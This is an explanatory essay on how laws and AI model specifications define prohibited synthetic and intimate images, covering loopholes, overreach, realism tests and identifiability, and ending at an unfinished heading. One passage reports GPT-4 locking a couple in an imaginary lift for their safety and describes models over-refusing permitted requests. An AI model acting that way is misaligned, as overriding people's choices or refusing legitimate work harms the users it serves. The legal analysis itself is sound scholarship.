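# Defining prohibited synthetic and intimate content in statutes and AI model specifications

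## How a definition of harm can fail in two directions

Laws, company policies and the written instructions that shape AI systems prohibit certain classes of content or conduct, such as threats, fraud or intimate images published without consent. Each of these classes is a *harm category*. Its definition usually consists of *elements*, conditions that must all hold for the definition to apply. For example, a ban on fake nude images might apply only if the image is synthetic, it is intimate, it shows an identifiable person, and that person did not agree to it.

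Image generators have strained these definitions by letting anyone with a photograph of a clothed person make a realistic picture of that person naked, a practice called *nudification*. Legislatures have responded with statutes such as the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. AI companies have written *usage policies*, which set out what customers may do with their systems, and *model specifications* (also called model specs or, by some developers, constitutions), which set out how their models should behave.

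### Who reads the definition

A court applies a definition after the event to one particular image, with evidence of how it came about, lawyers arguing for opposite readings, and a higher court that can correct a mistake. A platform decides with much less evidence and argument, and federal law gives it 48 hours from a valid notice to take down an intimate image. The law also shields the platform from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith, so a platform that is unsure what the definition covers has a strong incentive to delete. Some groups object that the person who posted the picture has no way to challenge the removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

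An AI model applies its rules within seconds of receiving a request. It typically has the user's words, perhaps an uploaded photograph, and no way to check who is in the picture or whether that person consented.

The graders that developers use in training are often AI models too. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. A copy of the model criticises a response using a principle drawn at random from a written list, and the original model revises the response accordingly. Later, a model judges which of two responses better fits a principle, and those judgments are used to train the final system. If the principle is "minimize harm", the grader may count only physical injury in one case and injury to reputation in the next. The paper compares the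 stages to legislation, adjudication and enforcement, and points out that the AI version has no counterpart to appellate review. Without such review, a grader's misreading can't be appealed before it is used to train the model.

### Loopholes, overreach and the readers who look for them

A rule has a *loophole* when its wording misses harmful content it was meant to prohibit. It has the opposite problem, *overreach*, when its wording covers legitimate content it was not meant to prohibit. Lawyers call these failures underinclusion and overinclusion.

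A single rule can be both too broad and too narrow. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined a statute that made it an offence to sleep in any railway station, and two men charged under it. The first was a passenger who fell asleep upright in his seat at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The second had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. If the statute exists to stop people using the station as a bedroom, it overreaches by covering the passenger and leaves a loophole for the man with the pillow.

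Reading the word "sleep" more or less strictly does not help here. Requiring deep sleep might exempt the passenger, but the rule would be even further from covering the man with the pillow. Including drowsiness would still cover the passenger. Fuller suggested taking "sleep" to mean something like spreading oneself out on a bench or floor to spend the night, which changes what the element is about.

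*Adversarial reinterpretation* means choosing a reading of a rule because it gives the result the reader wants. A user who wants to humiliate a colleague might do this by insisting that a bikini is not nudity. The people who enforce rules interpret them too. In an example from COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, a visitor on a scooter sees a sign reading "No vehicles in the park", decides that it must concern things that endanger pedestrians, like cars and motorcycles, and rides in. A police officer reads the same sign and issues a fine. Both may be acting in good faith, even though each reading suits its reader.

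In the Supreme Court case *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the defendant argued for a broad reading of the statute he was charged under and the government argued for a narrow one, the reverse of their usual roles. Helaman Hansen had taken nearly $2 million from more than 450 noncitizens by selling them a nonexistent route to US citizenship through "adult adoption". Prosecutors charged him under a statute against encouraging or inducing someone to enter or stay in the country unlawfully. American courts can strike down a law entirely if it restricts too much lawful speech, so Hansen argued that the statute was broad enough to criminalize a minister who welcomes undocumented people into the congregation. The Court said this tactic was wrong, though "understandable in light of the odd incentives created by the overbreadth doctrine".

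AI models can stretch a rule even when they have no stake in the result. He et al. put GPT-4, now an old model, in charge of an imaginary lift and told it to follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The prompt mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus and a couple who wanted to go to the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. A milder and more common fault is *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses a request that its own rules allow. To the user this looks like overreach in the rule, but it happens because the model misreads the rule, so redrafting may not fix it.

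A judge can read for purpose without reading adversarially. A judge who frees Fuller's passenger and fines the man with the pillow also departs from the ordinary meaning of "sleep", and may well be pleased with the outcome. But that judge applies one reading to both men and has to accept its consequences in the next case, whereas an adversarial reader drops a reading as soon as it no longer gives the result they want.

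### Closed lists, general standards and the park

Drafters have two basic ways to write an element. A *closed list* names every covered item, as when a definition of nudity lists particular body parts. A *general standard* leaves a judgment to the reader, such as whether a reasonable person would consider the image sexual. The classic discussion of the drawbacks of each uses a park as its example.

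In a lecture at Harvard in 1957, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked what a rule against taking vehicles into a public park forbids. It plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding penumbra of debatable cases. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, calls the park rule "the most famous hypothetical in the common law world".

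Fuller denied that words alone could settle even the core cases of a rule banning vehicles from a park. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller argued that nobody can say whether the rule forbids this without asking what the rule is for. In his view, people feel sure that the rule excludes an ordinary car only because any plausible purpose, whether quiet or the safety of people walking there, would require keeping it out.

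Schauer thinks Fuller damaged his own case with this argument. The truck is a puzzle because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had asked to plant a bed of poppies, no one would have seen a difficulty, so the word "vehicle" must have some meaning apart from the rule's purpose. Schauer adds that the truck is a slightly unlucky example, since a thing fixed to a plinth may no longer be a vehicle. He prefers the passenger in the station, who is physiologically asleep whatever anyone thinks of the statute, or the surgeon in Samuel Pufendorf's old example, who breaks a law against drawing blood in the streets by operating in an emergency. The terms "loophole" and "overreach" depend on Schauer's point, because if a rule simply meant whatever served its purpose, its wording could never conflict with that purpose.

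Hart returned to the park example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he used the term *open texture* to mean that any general rule is indeterminate at some point. Language is part of the cause, but Hart thought that even as an ideal, nobody should want a rule so detailed that it settled every case in advance. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are also unfinished. Suppose a child brings an electric toy car to the park. The people who made the rule chose quiet over cars and buses, but they never chose between quiet and a child's pleasure because the question had not occurred to them. Whoever rules on the toy car has to make that choice, which makes the rule's aim more definite.

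A closed list denies its readers that choice. This makes the law more predictable, since people can apply the list to themselves without asking an official. But in Hart's account, lawmakers who write such a list settle future cases "in the dark" and end up covering some that they would have wanted to leave out. For intimate images, a list also covers too little, because anyone who wants to degrade another person can consult it and stop just short of what it prohibits. No list is ever fully closed, because someone still has to decide, for example, whether a body part visible through wet fabric is "exposed". Hart observed that canons of interpretation cannot settle all such questions, because they consist of general words that need interpreting themselves.

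General standards can cover cases that nobody foresaw. Hart's examples are a "fair rate", a "safe system" of work, and the duty of reasonable care in negligence law. But people who must obey such a standard may learn what it required only when a court tells them that they have broken it. Legal systems reduce this problem by having an agency issue detailed regulations or by letting precedents accumulate. A paper by He and colleagues applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that how vague a rule can safely be depends on the institutions that guard against misreading it, and that AI training has few of them.

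Hart also observed that a firm rule works well when one feature of an act matters so much that hardly any surrounding circumstance would change the verdict. Lawmakers can therefore ban killing with a few exceptions, such as self-defence, instead of demanding "due respect for human life" and leaving the rest to judgment.

### The American legal tests

US courts have doctrines for dealing with flawed definitions, most of them based on the First Amendment's protection of speech. These doctrines limit governments, so a statute that defines intimate content has to satisfy them, but a private company's usage policy does not.

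Courts first ask whether a law is content-based or content-neutral. A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message, as the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains. Such laws are presumptively unconstitutional, as the Supreme Court repeated in March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about conversion therapy. They face *strict scrutiny*, under which the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Content-neutral laws face *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires only that the interest be important and that the law not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A few categories of speech, including obscenity, defamation and fraud, fall largely outside this protection.

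A ban defined by what a picture shows looks content-based, so courts would normally be expected to apply strict scrutiny. That became less certain in 2025, when the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to a Texas law requiring age checks on sexually explicit websites. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), a broad reading of the decision may extend intermediate scrutiny to other laws aimed at unprotected speech, even if they are content-based on their face.

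A litigant can challenge a law as applied to particular expression, or bring a *facial challenge* against the law as a whole. Facial challengers must usually show that the law is invalid in all its applications. *Overbreadth* is the exception for speech. A court will strike down a law that restricts a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate reach. Even someone whom the law may properly punish, like Hansen, can make this argument, because people who fear a broad law will keep quiet and may never come to court. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, gives the example of Los Angeles airport officials who wanted to stop solicitation and banned all "First Amendment activities", which included writing, talking and wearing a campaign button.

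Most overreach is far less severe, and most of it survives constitutional challenge. The Court in *Hansen* held that a law is overbroad only if its unconstitutional applications are realistic and far out of proportion to its lawful ones. The defendant could not name one prosecution for protected speech in 70 years.

He lost because the Court adopted a *narrowing construction*, which keeps a statute valid by reading it more narrowly than its words suggest. It read "encourages or induces" as specialized legal terms for criminal solicitation and for aiding and abetting, both of which require an intent to bring about a particular unlawful act. Under that reading, the statute does not cover the welcoming minister. The Court thought this was the best reading, but said it would have adopted it even if it were only "fairly possible". As a result, a content moderator or an AI model that relies only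 on the statute's text will now misjudge its scope.

*Vagueness* is a separate defect from overbreadth, and the airport ban was overbroad even though it was clear. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* explains that a criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot understand what it prohibits or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. Another reason for the doctrine, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, is that speakers facing an unclear boundary will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to. General standards are more vulnerable to vagueness challenges than closed lists.

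*Scienter* is the state of mind that a law requires for liability, such as knowledge, recklessness or intent. Requiring it protects people who break the law without realising. A statement is a threat because of what it conveys to the person who receives it, yet in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the Supreme Court still required proof of a culpable state of mind, so that fear of misjudging what is legal would not silence lawful speakers. Some genuine threats go unpunished as a result, so a scienter element reduces overreach but also creates a loophole.

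### Eight test cases

The following cases each put pressure on a different part of a definition.

- (A) Someone edits a clothed photograph of a real adult, without her consent, to show her naked.
- (B) Someone edits the same photograph to put her in a bikini.
- (C) Someone edits the same photograph to remove her religious head covering.
- (D) A satirist makes a realistic image of a politician with no shirt on.
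- (E) A cartoonist draws an obvious caricature of the same politician in the nude.
- (F) Someone generates a realistic nude of an adult who does not exist.
- (G) An adult edits her own photograph.
- (H) A surgeon shows a consenting patient a preview of how her body will look after an operation.

Case A is the ordinary car in the park. Any plausible purpose for a ban on fake intimate images takes it in, and few surrounding facts would change anyone's mind about it. G and H fall outside so long as the rule exists to protect the person in the picture, since that person has agreed. (A company that simply wants no nudity in its product might refuse both, but it would be pursuing a different aim.)

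Cases B to F are borderline. Whether a rule should cover them depends on its purpose, and people who support such rules have several different purposes in mind.

| Case | To keep sexual parts of the body private | To stop people degrading others through their image | To stop viewers taking a fake of a real person as genuine | To keep nudity off a service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, bikini | Outside | Inside | Inside | Outside |
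| C, head covering | Outside | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| D, realistic satire | Outside | Doubtful | Inside, if viewers believe it | Outside |
| E, nude caricature | Doubtful | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| F, invented adult | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |

Suppose a statute uses a closed list of body parts that leaves out B. If the legislature wanted to keep sexual parts of the body private, the list works as intended. If it wanted to prevent degradation, B is a loophole that an editor can easily use by leaving one garment on. The treatment of C, the removal of a head covering, can change even under a single purpose. If privacy extends beyond the sexual parts of the body to whatever a person chooses to keep covered, C becomes a central case.

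Some definitions contain a *realism test*, which requires that the image look authentic to a reasonable person. Of the two images of the politician, this test excludes E, the nude drawing, but not D, the shirtless joke, which the rest of the definition may still prohibit. That suits a rule against deception, because people don't mistake a cartoon for a photograph. It is backwards for a rule against degradation, which would then allow the nude drawing but could still prohibit the joke. F shows no real person, and only the last of these four purposes covers it. Calling its omission from a privacy law a loophole means judging that law by a different purpose.

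It is often unclear whose purpose counts. On Schauer's reading, Fuller meant by purpose what a reasonable person would see the law as serving, which may differ from what its drafters intended. The drafters may not have agreed among themselves either. He et al. note that ambiguous wording helps a bill to pass because each supporter can attach a preferred meaning to it. An adversarial reader who loses an argument about a rule's wording can then argue about its purpose. Courts can at least consult the record of a statute's passage, but AI training leaves graders no comparable record. Writing the purpose into the rule leaves less room for dispute about it and gives anyone who later scores the definition against cases like these a standard to use.

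## What counts as synthetic media

To prohibit fake images, drafters must distinguish them from ordinary photographs. They have done so based on the technology used, the changes made to an original, how real the result looks, and whether it deceives anyone. Most statutes combine at least two of these criteria.

### Four ways to define a fake

A technology-based definition covers whatever a certain kind of tool produces. If it says "made with AI", it excludes a forgery made by hand in a photo editor, even though that harms the victim just as much. It may also cover many innocent pictures, because phone cameras now use AI to sharpen and brighten photos. Viewers often can't tell from an image how it was made. Minnesota's 2023 law on election deepfakes uses a technology clause for a narrower purpose, to exclude human impersonators. The fake must depend substantially on "technical means" and not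 on another person's ability to impersonate the victim, so a comedian who convincingly impersonates Kamala Harris commits no offence.

Other definitions cover authentic pictures that someone has altered. US federal law has had such a provision since 1996 for "morphed" images, in which someone alters an innocent photograph of a real child so that the child appears to be engaged in sexual activity. This kind of definition is tied to the real person harmed, and it can cover clumsy edits as well as skilful ones. But it doesn't cover an image that a user generates by typing a celebrity's name into an image generator, because the user hasn't altered a photograph. A definition that covered every alteration would also include cropping, retouching and the surgeon's preview in case H.

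Nudification tools produce images that are partly real and partly computer-generated. Colorado prosecutors accused a young teenager of using one to combine three classmates' real faces and clothed bodies with generated nudity. In October 2025 the state's supreme court held that Colorado's child pornography statute had not covered such images until the legislature amended it, as The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *Colorado Child Porn Law Didn't Ban Deepfake Porn Until Recent Amendments* (2025).

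Realism concerns how an image looks, while deception also depends on how someone presents it. Viewers of a disaster film know that a photorealistic scene of a burning parliament is fictional, but the same scene may fool thousands if someone posts it as leaked footage. A drafter who chooses deception as the test also has to decide whether it means the maker's intent to deceive or the audience's false belief. Neither version covers a nudified photograph that all its viewers know is fake, even though it can humiliate the person shown.

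### "Digital forgery" and "deep fake"

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images online, with separate offences for authentic images and for fakes, which it calls *digital forgeries*. A digital forgery is an intimate depiction of an identifiable individual that also satisfies a technology clause and a realism test. An individual is identifiable if their face or another distinguishing feature appears with the image.

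The technology clause excludes very little. It names software, machine learning and artificial intelligence, then adds "any other computer-generated or technological means", so it covers even a twenty-year-old photo editor. An image generated from scratch also counts, because the word "including" before the phrase about altering an authentic picture makes alteration only an example.

The definition therefore depends mostly on its realism test. A reasonable person viewing the image "as a whole" must find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". The Act does not require that the publisher intended to deceive anyone, but for images of adults it does require that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it.

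A fake that fails the realism test is not a digital forgery, and it is unclear whether any other part of the Act covers it. Prosecutors might try the offence for authentic images, which refers to an "intimate visual depiction". The Congressional Research Service thinks this phrase may be broad enough to include altered images. However, the offence has "authentic" in its title and requires that the image was obtained or created in circumstances where the person depicted could reasonably expect privacy. That requirement fits a photograph taken in a bedroom much better than an edited holiday photo. The Act's takedown duty also uses the phrase "intimate visual depiction", so it is similarly unclear whether the duty covers these fakes.

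Article 3(60) of the European Union's AI Act defines a *deep fake* as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be ...". According to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*, the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on 20 July that split this definition into four criteria, all of which must be met.

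The American technology clause excludes nothing, but the European one excludes fakes made without AI. The European definition is otherwise far broader. It doesn't require nudity or even a person, so a fake picture of a real bridge collapsing qualifies. Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations* explains that the resemblance must be appreciable but need not be exact. The definition also doesn't require an intent to deceive. Some in the technology industry had hoped that the final guidelines would narrow the concept, but Reed Smith's *Always read the label* reports that they did not.

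In the AI Act, this broad definition triggers a duty to disclose, which has applied since 2 August 2026 to *deployers*, the people and organisations that use an AI system in their work. Ignoring the duty can lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's turnover, but deployers can still publish the image if they label it. A definition this broad would be alarming in a criminal statute. Congress made publishing a digital forgery of an adult punishable by up to two years in prison, so it had good reason to define the term more narrowly.

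### Where "indistinguishable" came from

The realism test in American law grew out of a dispute about images of children who do not exist. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban to any picture that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, and to material promoted in a way that "conveys the impression" that it shows a minor doing so. Congress worried, among other things, that prosecutors would soon be unable to prove that the child in a picture was real.

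The Supreme Court struck down both phrases as overbroad in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it had allowed states to ban child pornography even when it was not obscene, because making it involves abusing a child. In *Ashcroft*, the Court reasoned that an image made without any child "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The majority pointed out that "appears to be" would literally cover a Renaissance painting of a scene from mythology. The phrase would also cover a film of *Romeo and Juliet* with adult actors, if a jury thought they looked under 18 in an explicit scene.

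The phrase "conveys the impression" was a problem because it depended on advertising. A film with no sexual scenes involving minors could count as child pornography because its trailer suggested otherwise, and it would remain illegal for a later owner who had never seen the trailer. Defining a fake by whether it deceives raises a similar problem, since different people can present the same file differently.

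The challengers did not contest the provision on morphed images, so the Court did not rule on it. But the Court remarked that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are therefore closer to the material in *Ferber*. The same distinction separates case A, the nudified photograph of a real adult, from case F, the nude of an adult who does not exist.

Congress began rewriting the law within months. A bill in *House Report 107-526* replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable", and a version of that wording became law in the PROTECT Act of 2003. The U.S. Code now defines an indistinguishable depiction as one that an ordinary person would conclude is of an actual minor, and it excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

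The Senate Judiciary Committee's report *The PROTECT Act of 2003* (2003) explained that, since *Ashcroft*, defendants had routinely claimed that their images might be computer-generated, and prosecutors usually did not know who the children were. Under the bill's test, the prosecution could make its case by showing that the image looked real. To escape conviction, the defendant, who was more likely to know where the image came from, then had to prove that no actual minor was used to produce it.

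The scheme relied on the committee's finding that nearly all such material showed real children, because generating a convincing fake was prohibitively expensive and would remain so "for the foreseeable future". A realistic look was therefore good evidence of a real child. The finding no longer holds, because free image generators can now produce convincing fakes.

The same word has a different function in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Prosecutors don't need to show that a digital forgery might be genuine, because the charge is that it is fake. The realism test instead determines which fakes are serious enough to punish. It suits a law meant to prevent deception better than one meant to prevent degradation.

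### AI-generated images in the courts

Federal law also prohibits some images whether or not they look realistic. The section of the U.S. Code titled *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children* covers a visual depiction "of any kind", including drawings and cartoons, and the child need not exist. Its main offence requires the image to be obscene, which means roughly that it appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive and lacks serious value. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, and in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (reproduced by Counsel Stack), a case over anime images, the Eighth Circuit rejected the argument that it protects obscene images that show no real child.

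The Seventh Circuit limited this route on 25 August 2026. Prosecutors had charged Steven Anderegg with using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic obscene images of children, distributing them, sending them to a minor, and possessing them at home. The government conceded that none of the images in the charges showed an actual child. *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (LAW.co, 2026) upholds the dismissal of the possession charge and leaves the other charges in place.

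The court based this result on three precedents. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) makes an exception for child pornography, but only to protect the children abused in making it. *Ashcroft* holds that this reason does not extend to images made without children, so *Stanley* protected Anderegg's private possession of his images.

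The government argued that AI-generated images help offenders groom victims, normalise abuse, sustain the market for real material and make real victims harder to find. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had already rejected each argument in 2002. They had "some misgivings" about following a decision that predates modern image generators, but thought only the Supreme Court could change that decision. Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask the Court for guidance.

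The ruling's protection is limited. After the district court reached the same result in 2025, Tech Policy Press noted in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that someone who generates such images on a home computer can still be charged with producing them. *Anderegg* also does not protect fakes of real people, whose interests *Ashcroft* had treated separately. Under the ruling, an image does not lose constitutional protection merely because nobody can tell it from a photograph, so drafters need some further justification for banning realistic fakes, such as harm to the person shown.

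### Election deepfakes and satire

Laws against election deepfakes apply a realism test to political speech, where satire is common and First Amendment protection is strongest. Christopher Kohls, who posts as Mr Reagan, has challenged such laws in Minnesota and California. In July 2024 he published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". On YouTube he put "PARODY" in the title and added a notice that the sound or visuals were digitally generated. Elon Musk shared the video on X without the label, and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, reshared Musk's post.

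Minnesota's statute covers a recording or image "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows someone's actual speech or conduct. It is a crime to distribute one close to an election, without the consent of the person shown, in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law has no exception for satire, and in January 2025 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota held that it does not need one. According to the *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), parody in the constitutional sense is speech that nobody could reasonably take as stating facts, so it cannot meet the statute's realism test.

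On that reading, Kohls's labelled video was not a deep fake, so he faced no threat of prosecution and lacked *standing*, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. Franson did have standing, because she had shared the same video without the label and a reasonable viewer might have believed it. The judge refused to block the law for Franson, who had voted for it, because she had waited sixteen months to sue.

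The Eighth Circuit affirmed in February 2026. *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, from The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that Franson lost because of her delay and that the judges declined to offer "guidance" on whether the statute is constitutional. But they interpreted the statute's wording to dispose of Kohls's claim, and agreed that videos labelled as parody are not deep fakes. The case then returned to the district court, which may still rule on the First Amendment question.

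Kohls lost his motion, but two courts said his videos are legal. Satirists who don't label their work face more legal risk. Some satire works by fooling people for a few seconds, and a deadpan fake of a politician could meet Minnesota's definition even if its maker expected everyone to get the joke. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent to injure the candidate or influence the election, but much political satire is meant to do one or the other.

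California's Assembly Bill 2839, passed in 2024, restricted materially deceptive election content and allowed satire only if it carried a disclosure. For video, the disclosure text had to be at least as large as the largest other text on screen, which would have filled the frame of the plaintiff's video in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The federal judge in that case blocked most of the law in October 2024 and held in August 2025 that it violated the First Amendment, partly because of the satire provision. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

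The EU gives satire a lighter disclosure duty, which Covington describes as "attenuated, not eliminated". When a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic or satirical work, the deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that does not spoil the work. California's law also required satirists to add a label, so the main differences are how much room the label takes up and that California's law, unlike the EU's, had to satisfy the First Amendment.

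The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no satire exception. Its realism test excludes an obvious caricature like case E, but a realistic nude of a politician, made as satire, would meet the test. The defence would then have to argue that the image depicts "a matter of public concern", which the Act excludes from the offence, and a court might well doubt that a politician's invented naked body qualifies.

### Four images that strain the realism test

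The exact wording of a realism test greatly affects which images a definition covers. For example, if every other element is met, the three definitions probably classify four kinds of image as follows.

| Image | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Minnesota election law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, with a visible "AI-generated" label | Disputable | Outside | Inside |
| Drawn or painted style | Outside | Outside | Outside |
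| Crude but recognisable | Outside | Outside | Outside, unless it would fool someone |
| Absurd scene, realistic body | Doubtful | Outside, if nobody would believe it | Doubtful |

Suppose someone publishes a realistic nude of a former partner with "AI-generated" printed across the bottom. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers such an image only if a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish it from an authentic one. The defence would argue that the whole includes the label, and that anyone who reads the label knows the picture is not authentic. The Minnesota rulings lend this argument some support, since both courts treated a label as enough to make content unrealistic. Courts also resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

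The best reply is that the two statutes test different things. Minnesota's test is what a viewer would believe, which a label can change. The federal test is whether the image can be told apart from an authentic one. A label doesn't help to tell them apart, because a genuine photograph with the same words printed across it would look the same. The Senate Judiciary Committee had a similar worry in 2003, when it refused to treat a label as a defence under the PROTECT Act because this would lead to "rampant false labeling". Labels are also easy to remove. Kohls's video lost its label when Musk shared it, and anyone can crop a line of text from a picture.

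The reply seems stronger for intimate images, because a label does little to help the person shown. But the phrase "as a whole" counts against it, and a court that cares more about fair warning than about purpose could side with the defence. The question hardly arises in the EU, because deployers must label deep fakes, and that duty would make no sense if labelling a deep fake meant it no longer counted as one.

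Whether a law tests for belief or resemblance will matter more as people get used to AI-generated images. Viewers who have learned to distrust every surprising video may not believe even a flawless fake. A law that tests for belief would then cover less each year even as fakes improve, while a law that tests for resemblance would not have this problem.

Drawn images are easier to classify, but their exclusion is harder to justify. An explicit cartoon of a named colleague falls outside all three definitions, even if it carefully reproduces her face and workplace. This protects caricature, which is a strong reason for the rule, but it also lets a harasser avoid the definitions by running a realistic fake through a watercolour filter. The PROTECT Act excludes "paintings" by name, and it is unclear whether an AI image in the style of an oil painting counts as one.

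A crude fake, such as a face pasted onto another body with the join showing, fails the realism test even if people easily recognise the victim. Current tools produce few crude fakes by accident, but a user can deliberately add a flaw by asking for a hand with six fingers. The Senate committee warned of a similar tactic, in which offenders would slightly alter images of real children to make them look computer-generated. The words "as a whole" help the victim in such cases, because a reasonable person looking at the entire picture on a phone may not notice the sixth finger, and a court need not let one small flaw outweigh the rest of the picture.

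Judging an image "as a whole" works against the victim when the scene is absurd. Nobody would think a photorealistic image of a real woman riding a dragon naked, viewed as a whole, was a photograph of a real event. Yet a viewer could easily suppose that someone had taken her body from a genuine nude photograph and added the dragon later. That viewer would then believe they were seeing her real naked body, which is the belief a privacy law is meant to prevent.

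The Minnesota judge dealt with both halves of this problem in a political setting, treating a physically impossible image differently from an implausible statement in a convincing voice. Franson had also shared a picture of Governor Tim Walz waving so hard that his forearms flew off, and the judge was "quite confident" that no reasonable person would think it real. The state also argued that the unlabelled Harris video was too implausible to be realistic, since no candidate would say such things about herself. The judge disagreed, reasoning that a claim people would dismiss in print can persuade them when they seem to see and hear it. The image of the woman on the dragon combines an impossible scene with a convincing body, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not make clear which should decide the case.

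## Who counts as an identifiable person

Someone who posts a fake nude can claim that it shows nobody in particular, or that the woman in it is somebody else. Whether that defence works depends on how the law connects a picture to a person. Some statutes require the person to be identifiable from the picture alone, while others also allow identification from an accompanying name or message.

### The two parts of the federal definition

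The U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act protects an *identifiable individual*. The person must appear "in whole or in part" in an intimate visual depiction, and their "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic", such as a unique birthmark, must be "displayed in connection with" it.

The requirement that the person appear is easy to apply to an authentic photograph. But if someone generates a nude from scratch, the woman it resembles was never photographed for it, and a defence lawyer can argue that she does not "appear" in it. The bill that U.S. senators introduced in June 2024 addressed this by treating a person as appearing in an image if a deepfake depicts them so realistically that a reasonable person would believe they are really in it.

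The final Act has no such clause and leaves "appears" undefined. The lawyer's argument should still fail, because Congress wrote the forgery offence to cover AI-generated images of identifiable individuals. If "appears" covered only people who had stood in front of a camera, much of that offence would be pointless.

The second part of the definition is looser than the word "identifiable" suggests, because a visible face is enough even if no viewer can identify the person. Pictures without a face are harder to classify.

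Suppose a man posts an authentic nude photograph of his former partner, cropped at the neck, with her full name and employer written underneath. The prosecution would argue that a name distinguishes a person better than any birthmark, and that "displayed in connection with" must cover more than what is visible in the picture. The defence would reply that the Act's examples are all physical features. It could also cite the 2022 federal law that lets victims of such disclosures sue, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, under which a person may be identifiable "from information displayed in connection with the visual depiction". Congress borrowed that law's definition of an intimate depiction for the criminal statute but left out this phrase, so a court could infer that it did not want captions to count.

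The defence has the better textual argument, and any real ambiguity would count in its favour. That would leave a loophole for anyone who crops out a woman's face and types her name. The defendant would lose this argument if he put her profile photo next to the nude, because her face would then be displayed in connection with it. A username alone is weaker evidence than a full name, but if it links to an account that shows her face, prosecutors could argue that the link is a sufficient connection.

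### Recognisable to whom

A private person usually has most to fear from colleagues and relatives, who can recognise her in a picture with very little help. If the law covered only people whom a stranger could name, it would protect celebrities and few others.

WomensLaw's *§ 7802. Definitions* gives a state definition under which a person is "identifiable" if someone else can recognise them, either from the image alone or from the image together with identifying information displayed with it. Recognition by one sister or colleague is therefore enough, and a name in the caption counts as identifying information. The definition excludes a picture that only the victim recognises. This is defensible because nobody else could confirm her claim, but it gives little comfort to a woman who knows that the man who posted the picture could name her at any time.

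In a 1984 case about advertising, New York's highest court held that a picture without a face can still be a "portrait or picture" of someone under the state's privacy law, provided that the person can be identified from the photograph itself and not just from a caption. According to LexPlug's *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts, Inc*, a photographer took pictures of Susan Cohen and her four-year-old daughter bathing nude in a stream on private property, then sold one that showed them from behind for use in magazine advertisements. Under the court's rule, an acquaintance can make the identification, as Cohen's husband did in this case.

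At the other extreme, a 2015 Texas statute covers an image if its disclosure reveals the person's identity in any manner, including through information that a third party provides in response. This closes the loophole for posters who let commenters name the person, but it also means that one element of the crime can depend on what a stranger does after the image is posted.

For authentic nude photographs, the two federal laws and the § 7802 definition probably compare as follows.

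| What viewers see | Federal crime (2025) | Federal civil action (2022) | § 7802 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, no name | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| No face, name in the caption | Doubtful | Probably inside | Inside |
| No face, a birthmark that only she would recognise | Probably inside | Probably inside | Outside |
| No face, a commenter later adds her name | Doubtful | Disputable | Disputable |

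Platforms have to act on much less information. Under the federal takedown process, the person in the picture or their representative sends a signed request with contact details, the location of the image and a statement that they believe in good faith that it is not consensual. The Act does not require proof of identity. Victims who recognise themselves in a faceless picture may therefore be able to get it removed, but so may people who falsely claim to be in it. The National Association of Attorneys General notes that the Act has no safeguards against malicious complaints, whereas the main US law on copyright takedowns penalises frivolous ones and lets the accused person respond.

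### A real face on an invented body

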